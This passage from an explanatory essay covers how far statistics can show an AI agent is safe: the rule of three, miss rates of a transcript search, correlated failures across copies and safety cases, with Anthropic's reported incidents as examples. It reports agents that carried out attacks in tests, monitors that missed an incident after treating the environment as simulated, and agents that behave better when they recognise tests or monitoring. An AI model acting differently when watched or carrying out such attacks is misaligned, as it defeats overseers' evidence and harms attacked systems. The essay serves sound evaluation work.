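How many incidents the search would miss is also unclear. Finding the four known ones again is only weak evidence that it would miss few, because a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. The initial scan could have missed harm that left no trace of internet access, such as damage to files inside a company's own network.

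Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts adds another risk, because a reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent may miss the cases that matter most. Anthropic tested a different set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

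Anthropic could measure the miss rate by planting invented incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all of 300 varied examples, the miss rate for incidents like those would be below about 1%, by the rule of three. This estimate would not cover kinds of incident that nobody thought to plant.

### When a clean record proves little

The search looked backwards, at models that were already in use or under test. A developer usually wants to know about the next one.

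Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each has too few on its own. That is reasonable if each release is a small change from the last, but a new language model may be a much bigger change. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, two later models did severe harm less than half as often. If the rate can fall that far between versions, it could also rise.

Strictly speaking, a developer has to start counting harmless tasks from zero again with each release. To show that a new model causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, the developer would need three million harmless tasks. A busy service might complete that many within days, whereas a car company would wait years for comparable evidence about deaths. But the service would complete them after release, when any harm is real. Releasing the model to a small share of users first would limit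 the damage but wouldn't remove this problem.

An agent may well behave better when it recognises a test, in which case only the tests it mistakes for real work are good evidence of how often it causes harm in real work. If an agent causes no harm in 10,000 tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of harm at 0.03%. But if it recognised 96% of those tests, only 400 count, and the limit rises to 0.75%. Similarly, if the agent can tell when somebody is monitoring its real work, a record of monitored tasks would be weak evidence about unmonitored ones.

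The condition of independence is especially hard to meet with copies of an agent. If a million copies work for 100 days without serious harm, and copies fail independently, the record contains 100 million trials and the rate of serious harm is below 3 in 100 million per copy per day. But if a particular kind of message spreading across the web would make all the copies fail on the same day, there have been only 100 trials, one for each day, and the chance of such a failure could be as high as 3% a day. Analysts cannot tell from the record which case they are in. They can look for shared causes by giving many copies the same unusual input, but they have to guess which inputs to try.

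### Joining the evidence into a safety case

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, developers in some industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a top-level claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

Waymo's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". It groups the ways the system could cause harm, sets a standard for each group, and checks every new software release against those standards before using it. It then uses crash statistics to test whether the process worked. A good injury record is therefore evidence for the process as well as for the safety of the cars, though the closed lanes are evidence of a gap in the process.

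Anthropic's assessment of the 2026 incidents contains most of the parts of a formal safety case, though it isn't one. The company concludes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that safeguards would provide further protection if it occurred.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing as serious has happened in other tests or in training | The search of 481 million transcripts | How many incidents the search would miss |
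| Ordinary use lacks the conditions that led to the attacks | All four incidents came from tests that told the model to attack | How often customers create similar conditions |
| Newer models are less likely to act this way | Simulated reconstructions | Whether the models behave the same outside a simulation |
| Safeguards would stop most of what remains | Tests of the safeguards on the three main incidents | How they would do on a different kind of incident |

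According to Anthropic, the cyberattack filters in one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and those in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. The approximation 3 / n is too crude for three cases, but the exact formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, so filters that stop three attacks out of three could still miss up to 63% of similar ones.

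Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates would also be a mistake, because the safeguards may not fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if one well-argued excuse gets past all three, the combined miss rate could be close to 10%.

Better measurements could strengthen each row of the table, but they could not show that the table covers enough of the dangers. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, and says that other gaps probably remain. Someone has to judge whether the list of dangers is complete enough to release the model, and neither the rule of three nor a larger search can replace that judgement. A written safety case at least lets outsiders see where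 the developer made that judgement and propose dangers that the developer left out.
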